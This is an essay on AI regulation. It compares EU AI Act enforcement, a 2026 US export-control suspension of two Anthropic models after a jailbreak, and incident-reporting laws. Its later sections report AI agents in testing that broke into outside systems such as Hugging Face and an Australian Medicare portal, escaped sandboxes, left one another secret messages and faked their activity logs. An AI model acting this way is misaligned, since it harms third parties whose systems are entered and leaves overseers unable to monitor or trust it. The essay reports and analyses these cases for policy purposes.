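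Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The article sets no such condition for its most severe measure, taking the model off the market. Read literally, it lets the Commission recall a model on weaker evidence than it needs to demand an extra safeguard. EU courts would probably reject that reading, because the principle of proportionality also binds the Commission and a recall restricts a company far more than a safeguard does.

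*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets the European Commission act faster. Before it opens proceedings for a fine, the Commission may order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a "risk of serious damage" to health, safety or another public interest. It must also make a "prima facie" finding that the provider broke the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a violation at first sight. The Commission therefore can't use this power against a company that appears to have followed the rules, however dangerous its model looks.

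A company might also challenge the Commission's power to keep a model off the market. The regulation is based on two provisions that let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that can lead to fines, and this power arguably goes beyond such arrangements. OSHA's benzene limit failed on a similar objection.

### Is compulsory model evaluation proportionate?

Model evaluation is the clearest example of something the EU requires but SB 53 leaves to the developer. The requirement must meet the four conditions of proportionality, although EU courts usually give legislators wide discretion on technically complex questions.

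Preventing cyberattacks and biological attacks is a legitimate aim. A company could object that the feared harms are conjecture, which cannot justify precautionary measures under *Pfizer*. Virkkunen says that the risks are now mainly in cybersecurity and describes biological weapons as a possible future problem. The 2026 intrusions show that the cybersecurity risk is more than conjecture. The objection is stronger for the more remote risks, but testing is one of the few ways to find out whether those risks are real.

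It is harder to say whether evaluation helps. Developers complain that the science of testing is immature, and models sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test. In TVN24's Polish report *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen acknowledges that advanced models are increasingly difficult to assess and that good evaluation takes expertise and enough time. The Commission has responded by sending companies guidance on external evaluation, recruiting the scientific panel and appointing Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. These steps should improve the tests, but they are not evidence that better tests prevent harm.

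Tests can also cause harm, as the 2026 intrusions showed. A duty to test for hacking ability therefore helps only if companies contain the models they test. Article 55 partly addresses this by requiring companies to mitigate risks from a model's development as well as its use.

A lighter alternative would be to make companies publish whatever tests they choose to run, as California does. Large developers already test their models, so they can argue that requiring tests adds little. Virkkunen replies that competition is now so intense that companies may release products they have not tested enough. The Commission has the better argument on this point, because a company in a hurry could still choose easy tests and publish those.

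The need for outside access is more debatable. Google signed the Code but warned that requirements could hold back European AI if they expose trade secrets or delay approvals. The July 2026 rules allow access to source code, model weights and anything else the provider's employees can use, for evaluations that the AI Office runs or commissions. The Commission can also require a company to switch off logs of what the evaluators do.

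The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation," and the Commission must specify it in advance. Outside experts have to declare their interests and maintain security and confidentiality. When appointing them, the Commission considers their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the company can raise doubts about their independence. These safeguards address much of the objection, but model weights are very valuable to a thief. If evaluators could learn as much by working on the company's servers, that would meet the necessity condition better than giving them a copy of the weights.

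The low threshold also makes it harder to justify some duties as necessary. A full external evaluation of a model well behind the current leaders may only repeat what tests of stronger models have already shown. The Code's exception for models about as safe as ones already assessed reduces the burden, and the Commission could reduce it further by raising the threshold.

The last condition is that the burden of evaluation must not exceed its benefits. In July 2025, the leaders of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's application, arguing that complex rules were damaging Europe's competitiveness. The Commission refused. A 2026 package of amendments postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which were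 already in force.

Virkkunen says about ten companies have the most developed models. If evaluation cost each of them $10 million a year, an invented figure, the total would be roughly $100 million. In the SB 1047 example, duties that cost this much broke even against a 1 percent annual chance of a $100 billion disaster if they removed a tenth of the risk. If the annual chance were 0.1 percent, evaluation would have to remove all of the risk to break even.

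The duty to run adversarial tests for cyberattack capabilities meets all four conditions fairly easily. Requiring an external evaluation of every model trained with more than 10^25 operations is harder to defend, mainly because the evidence that it reduces the more remote risks is weak and the threshold poorly matches current capabilities.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported them on August 26.

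The Commission sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. About ten, those with the most advanced models, had to answer questions about safety, including how they used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. About 20 received questions about copyright and training data. The Commission did not need to suspect a company of a violation to send it questions.

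Although the documents were titled "Simple request for information," providers of general-purpose models must answer them. The European Commission's *Article 91* says the provider "shall supply" the information. Ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For certain AI systems, Mondaq explains, a company may ignore a simple request.

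The Commission became more forceful as companies and researchers disclosed more intrusions. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order." He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

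In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients of the August requests. That month, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

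Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, which supports the Commission's case because the agents escaped during testing. But the duties bind companies that put models on the EU market, so that case would be weaker for an internal model that the company has never offered there. Models on the market before August 2, 2025, also have until August 2027 to comply.

By November 9, every company had answered the August requests and the AI Office was analyzing the replies. On November 6, it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

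Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. She described investigations as a possible next step, which suggests that the Commission was still only asking questions in the investigation reported in October.

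The AI Office may need to examine models and test environments itself, because a company can't supply facts it doesn't have in response to a request for information. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies. The scientific panel held its second regular meeting on November 23, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The enforcement steps reported by early December did not include a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a restriction on any model, so the stricter triggers in Articles 92 and 93 remained untested in practice.

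## National-security powers: the 2023 reporting order and the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government went further than the EU in June 2026, when it in effect forced two of Anthropic's AI models off the market. The Commerce Department used export control law to bar foreign nationals from accessing them, and Anthropic then switched both off for everyone. In 2023, President Joe Biden had used a different national-security law to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. Congress wrote neither law with AI models in mind, and critics objected both times that officials were stretching powers meant for threats to the nation.

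### A reporting duty under a defense supply law

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models," meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, and how they protected both. They also had to report the results of adversarial tests, including tests of whether a model could copy itself, exploit software flaws or help someone make a biological weapon. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure SB 1047 later used, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too.

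Biden's 2023 reporting order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Lawfare describes the Act's main powers of compulsion as designed for steel mills and tank factories. Biden used the Act's separate authority to gather information, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) notes, rather than ordering anyone to produce anything. This authority lets the president require reports, inspect property and take sworn testimony as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to administer the Act. He can also use it to study whether US industry can support the national defense. He does not have to find that an emergency exists.

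The department sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, companies would disclose any covered training run or cluster they planned for the next six months. The department would then send detailed questions, which companies would have 30 days to answer. Officials estimated that at most 15 companies crossed the thresholds and that the reports would take about 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. The department would keep the answers confidential.

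The department connected the rule to defense by arguing that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were building AI models into their products. It said the government therefore needed to know which models existed, whether they were reliable and whether an enemy could disable them. It also said the government had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

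Critics thought this connection was too weak. At a U.S. House hearing, a member from South Carolina asked, "What does this have to do with defense production?" She cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general who considered the reporting duty unlawful, and complained that the new powers had no logical end date because AI was not going away. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said there was no national emergency on AI, according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises.

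Rounds's objection is the weakest of these, because the survey power does not depend on an emergency. The objection about purpose is stronger, because the president may collect information only to administer the Act, which is mainly about supply. The Act does define national defense to include homeland security, so a model that could help with a biological attack is relevant to national defense. But the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, weakened the government's case by describing the reports as vital for making AI models meet strict standards of safety and reliability. That purpose is closer to general safety regulation than to a study of what industry can supply. The one-time survey was therefore easier to defend under the Act than quarterly reports with no end date.

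There was also little evidence of danger in 2023. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* objected that nobody knew whether even the most advanced models could help with biological warfare, hacking or self-replication. The 2026 intrusions have since shown that they can help with hacking. But the lack of evidence in 2023 was already a reason to require reports that put little burden on developers, just as it was a reason for SB 1047's process rules.

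President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (NIST, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*), before the department had finalized the rule. Another order that month required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). When a president creates a reporting duty alone, the next president can revoke it immediately on taking office.

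### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

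Officials learned of Amazon's report and called Anthropic on Friday, June 12. At 5:21 p.m. that day, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a license before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

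Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

### Two accounts of the danger

On the evening of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. But Anthropic had already reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

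Reuters, which saw the letter, reports in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. This account is compatible with Anthropic's complaint, because officials can name such a danger without explaining why they believe it exists.

Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak revealed nothing special about Fable 5. It tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had reasons to play down the problem, since it had lost its two best products while preparing to go public, but outsiders could check its comparison by running the same tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

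Administration officials gave a more serious account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave users the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If so, Anthropic's comparison would not answer their concern, because reproducing one demonstration does not show that a weaker model can do everything else the workaround unlocked. The public evidence does not show which account is right.

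The two sides also disagree about Anthropic's response. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" and of not taking the request to fix the problem seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company never refused to fix anything, and that officials at first gave no details and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. A White House official later called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours," according to Politico's reporting in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. These accounts come from anonymous people with reputations to protect, and they provide little evidence about whether the model was dangerous.

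Officials also gave reasons that called for different remedies. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reports that one official said the models had to stay restricted until the government had strengthened its own security, which could take several weeks. Officials had also worried about a South Korean telecommunications company to which Anthropic had given access to Mythos, according to a press report in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Lawmakers Demand Answers*. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak or drop a customer, but it could not secure the government's computers, and it had no way to know which of these steps would end the suspension.

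Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If the center said that about the old safeguards, the emergency looks less serious, but this is Anthropic's report of the center's opinion. Lutnick's only public explanation was that the bureau had evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) found it unclear what had changed the government's assessment.

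### Stretching export law

Lutnick based the order on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules against sending technology to foreign military intelligence. He used an "is informed" letter, which the department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a license for a specific transaction. The department has often sent such letters to chip exporters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

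The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two main legal problems. First, people normally use these models over the internet, and the bureau has advised since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. A bill in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now. Second, the military-intelligence rules name particular countries, whereas Lutnick's letter applied to every foreigner in the world, so even a Canadian employee of an American law firm needed a license.

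The 2026 suspension stretched legal authority further than Biden's 2023 reporting order did. The Defense Production Act plainly lets a president demand information from industry, so the dispute over Biden's order was about which information it covered, whereas in 2026 the department's authority over this kind of access was itself in dispute.

| | Reporting order, 2023 | Suspension, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
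| Danger named | Misuse or failure of powerful models in general | Use of two models by foreign military intelligence |
| Companies covered | Every developer above the threshold | Anthropic |
| Burden | About 5,000 hours of work a year across the industry, as proposed | Loss of two leading models for all users |
| Explanation | A public order and a proposed rule open to comment | A private letter, with brief public statements later |
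| End date | None | None |

The reporting order was in effect a standing duty, so the public-interest ground would have suited it better. Lawmakers could then have debated whether the information was worth 5,000 hours without arguing about an emergency. The suspension needed the present-threat ground, because a general interest in safety would not justify stopping one company's product that evening.

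### Speed and secrecy

A present threat can justify acting within hours. If a jailbreak gives strangers a powerful hacking tool, they can use it for as long as the discussion continues. The threat can also justify secrecy, because publishing the method would tell attackers how to repeat it.

But that is a reason to keep the details from the public, not from Anthropic, which needed them to repair its safeguards. Even if officials had intelligence about a foreign buyer that they could not share, they could have explained the technical part of their concern or briefed Anthropic employees with security clearances.

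Secrecy also makes it harder to find mistakes. When Cambridge ordered vaccinations in 1902, anyone could see that the city had smallpox. The evidence against Fable 5 was a private report by another company, Amazon, so few people could have corrected officials who misread it. Officials had good reason to take the report seriously because Amazon is a cloud provider with deep expertise, but finding a flaw in a safeguard doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do with it.

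Courts are only a weak check on such orders. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger mainly has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on June 23, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company argues in its complaint that the order went beyond the Act. The department withdrew the order a week later. A court can dismiss a case as moot once there is nothing left to undo, but the government's claim that it may reimpose the controls is a reason not to dismiss this one.

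Officials who can secretly use a power against one company can also use it to punish a company they dislike. In February 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In August, a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic illegal, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), while a narrower case continued in another court. This is good evidence that part of the government had treated Anthropic unlawfully, but it does not show that Lutnick had the same motive.

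There is also evidence against that suspicion. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that on June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Officials were therefore worried about more than one company. But the government made that request before a wide release, whereas it gave Anthropic a binding order after one. Anthropic's alleged refusal to cooperate might explain the difference, but outsiders can't judge whether it does without a common written standard.

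### The case for acting first

A defender of the suspension can argue that wrongly leaving Fable 5 available could have done far more harm than wrongly suspending it. If the suspension was a mistake, customers lost a useful product for less than three weeks, whereas foreign intelligence services might have used an available model to break into hospitals or power companies, and no court could have undone that afterward. Officials also believed that they had proof and that Anthropic was not listening. A law that required a hearing before every order would be dangerous in a real emergency.

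Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 percent of such alarms are false, a mistaken 18-day suspension costs $300 million, and a hearing would expose half of the false alarms. A one-day hearing before the order would save an average of $90 million per alarm (0.6 × 0.5 × $300 million). But the other 40 percent of alarms are real, and in those cases a hearing leaves the model available for another day. If the chance of a $10 billion attack on that day is 1 percent, the delay costs an average of $40 million per alarm, so the hearing is worthwhile. At 3 percent, the delay costs $120 million, and officials should suspend the model before holding a hearing.

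If they suspend the model at once and finish the hearing two days later, they avoid 16 of the 18 days of a mistaken suspension. This saves an average of $80 million without leaving the model available in the meantime. The hearing could still lead to the release of a dangerous model. But because the model is already off, urgency justifies only postponing the hearing by a few days, not skipping it.

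US law has long allowed the government to act first and hear objections later. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy food that its inspectors considered unfit to eat, without first hearing the owner, because the owner could sue later. A judge in that lawsuit could hear evidence about whether the food was rotten. Anthropic's position was worse in that respect, because a judge reviewing an export order may never consider whether the model was dangerous.

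### What would have made the suspension legitimate

Officials could have given Anthropic the technical evidence along with the order. Even an hour's warning would have let the company propose a narrower measure, such as blocking cybersecurity requests while leaving the rest of Fable 5 running. The order also locked out Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped repair the safeguards. Lutnick's exemptions of June 26 show that the department could write a narrower order once it had worked out the details.

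The written reasons should have identified the dangerous ability, explained what Fable 5 added to tools already available, and stated what fix would be enough. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much new ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack that ability helps with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. A government should not let a developer write the standard for suspending its own products, but these are sensible criteria. A high score would justify acting within minutes, but a suspension over a low-scoring jailbreak would be hard to defend.

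Over the first weekend, government testers could have tried Amazon's technique on rival models that were still on sale. If those models gave equally dangerous answers, suspending Fable 5 alone protected almost nobody, and officials would have had to widen the order or end it. If only Fable 5 gave such answers, the department would have had a strong answer to Anthropic. On June 18, four House members from both parties asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

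An expiry date would have forced officials to review the evidence again. The order could have lapsed after seven days, for example, unless Lutnick renewed it with written findings. He could have kept renewing it during a repair that took several weeks, but he would have had to explain each extension. Within the first seven days, a judge with an independent technical adviser could have examined any secret evidence in private and narrowed the order if it went too far.

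None of these steps would have prevented the suspension on June 12, so the best argument for acting without them is that it gives the government more bargaining power. Under an open-ended order, Anthropic strengthened its safeguard within weeks and promised the government more. It might have conceded less if it had expected a judge to lift the order in a few days. But some of those promises went well beyond the jailbreak. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of June 30 lists commitments to detect security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments, and offered no hearing or appeal. The department thus used an emergency order to get one company to accept what amount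 to standing duties, without a public rule that applied to its competitors.

Unpredictable orders can also weaken the security they are meant to protect. Five senators argued in a letter from the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026) that customers who fear sudden shutdowns may turn to Chinese models. They conceded that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns, but asked it to explain what notice, deadlines and appeals a company could expect. Like Anthropic, they wanted Congress to put the process into law. Some of the bills now before Congress would create emergency orders of this kind.

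Standing duties could make such orders more accurate. Under Biden's rule, officials would have had several companies' test results on earlier models, and could have started checking on the first evening whether Fable 5 was as ordinary as Anthropic claimed. The rule's quarterly reports would still have come too late to reveal a jailbreak that researchers found within three days of release.

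## The 2026 agent intrusions and the duty to report incidents

Officials suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because another company had told them about a flaw in it. Nobody warned officials the next month, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one.) Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Over the following months, the public learned of intrusions by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google too. California's new reporting law did not cover the best known of these intrusions.

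### Who found the intrusions, and when

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13. The company stopped it, reported it to law enforcement and described it publicly on July 16 without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own network on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its models' role on July 21.

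OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first warning sign to late May, when one of the company's teams saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

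The Medicare case took far longer to surface. On June 18, an OpenAI agent was looking up medical spending for an internal test when it got past repeated blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It read non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The company discovered the intrusion by August 12, during a review of billions of past agent runs. It told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the access (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who made the breach public later that month, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said it had spent the time after the discovery "validating and investigating the facts."

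Government papers released in November show delays on both sides. OpenAI had emailed a mailbox for public tip-offs. Services Australia, which runs the portal, checked that mailbox once a day. Staff read the email on September 11, then confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on September 19, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

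Of the 93 days between the intrusion and that last date, about 55 passed before OpenAI noticed the intrusion, 29 more passed before it sent its email, and the last 9 passed inside the government. A reporting deadline for developers could have shortened only the 29-day delay. A law would have to make companies watch their agents more closely to shorten the 55 days before discovery.

Other intrusions came out piecemeal. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations in misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to the Ukrainian outlet bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. Mission Local reports that by September Meta had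 disclosed unauthorized access to outside systems and Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to the May takeover of a German website. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had warned in July, two months after Google's test, that other developers might have had similar failures without revealing them.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and the EU's AI Act all require developers to report serious incidents. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its incident clauses, in the amending bill published by the New York State Senate, copy California's definition but shorten the deadline. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act sets the duty, and the Code of Practice adds detail for the companies that signed it.

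| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Death or bodily injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk | Same | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
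| Incidents without harm | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | None listed separately |
| Exclusion for tests | Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it | Same | None |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
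| Urgent cases | 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same | Under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |

Both states define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

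At a legislative hearing on August 10, a California emergency services official said that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local reports. Nobody had died or been injured, and no public estimate put the damage near $1 billion. The remaining possible ground for a report was SB 53's clause on deception. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but in the text that AGORA reproduces, the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior," meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability.

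The agents also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much like deceiving the developer. California could have argued that the clause applied, but it would also have had to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company that considers an AI takeover impossible could sincerely conclude that it has nothing to report. The duty to provide evidence therefore depends on the question that the evidence should help to answer.

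The Medicare intrusion is an easier case. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report it, because it injured nobody, did little damage and involved no known deception of OpenAI. For both incidents, the RAISE Act would probably lead to the same results as SB 53. If the definition had covered the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 27 under California's deadline and by about August 15 under New York's. New York's deadline can also run from when a developer learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a company gains no time by delaying a formal finding.

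The 24-hour rule protects people less than it seems to, because in both states it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If an agent took over a hospital's network, the developer would usually not have to report it until a patient was hurt, unless the deception clause applied.

A spokesperson for the California office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." That limit is reasonable, since a flood of reports about phishing emails would help nobody, but a law could exclude phishing and still cover cases where a developer's own model enters someone else's computers without authorization. Senator Wiener believes that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill listed a model acting without a user's request as an example of a reportable incident,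 although OpenAI could still have disputed whether the intrusion demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, is a better basis for requiring a report on the Hugging Face break-in. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach as five days. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20, so the report would have been due by July 25. Signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

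OpenAI could object that an internal research model did most of the damage and that the Act covers models on the EU market. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun offering to selected partners in June, also took part. A company outside the Code could argue that the Act's own definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk AI systems and does not address Article 55, so it does not settle this. The Commission could not have enforced the duty in July, because its powers began only on August 2, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

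Even under the Code, the case for requiring a report on the Medicare intrusion is weaker, because the Code covers only serious breaches and Services Australia rated the impact "low". OpenAI did file a report with the Commission about the German website, a dormant wiki that its agents had used to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission would not disclose when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay."

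None of the incident clauses requires a developer to notify an organization whose systems its model entered. OpenAI could have promptly sent a complete report to authorities in California, New York or Brussels and still left Services Australia unaware of a flaw in its systems.

### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had passed the warning to other airlines.

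Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others who work in US aviation. NASA removes identifying details, then sends alerts about urgent hazards and publishes reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA does not regulate airlines, so a pilot can admit a mistake without handing evidence to the agency that could suspend their license. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt.

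The state AI laws copied the confidentiality but did little to help developers learn from one another's incidents. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act exempts incident reports from public records requests, and its anonymized yearly summaries start in 2028, a year after California's. Yearly summaries would be too slow to warn competitors if a developer's agents had found a way out of a test in May. California lets members of the public submit reports through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so Hugging Face could have filed one. State officials must review developers' reports, but they can choose whether to review those from the public.

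Confidentiality would also work less well for AI than for aviation. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among many thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and any useful description of the Hugging Face break-in would identify OpenAI. Immunity is also harder to justify for a company than for a pilot. A pilot who misreads an altitude gains little from the error, while a company that skimps on containment saves money. A sensible adaptation would protect the engineer who reports a problem but would not excuse the employer.

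The EU has taken a modest step in this direction, since the Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this principle to the EU's rules on data breaches and doubts whether it will hold in practice.

Publicity can do harm before a flaw is fixed, and victims may also want secrecy. On September 18, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the Medicare breach "without mutual agreement." The portal had been offline for three days by then, so copycats could no longer exploit the flaw there, although officials were still checking logs. Some secrecy is easy to defend during the days a repair takes, but the weeks when only the developer knew about the breach are harder to defend.

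Independent investigators also have more freedom in aviation. The Safety Board decides what to examine after a crash, whereas METR and Redwood Research, the two nonprofits that investigated the agents' behavior at Hugging Face, had to accept OpenAI's terms. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of the agents' activity, starting in late June, although it had seen irregular behavior in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

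### People who never agreed to the risk

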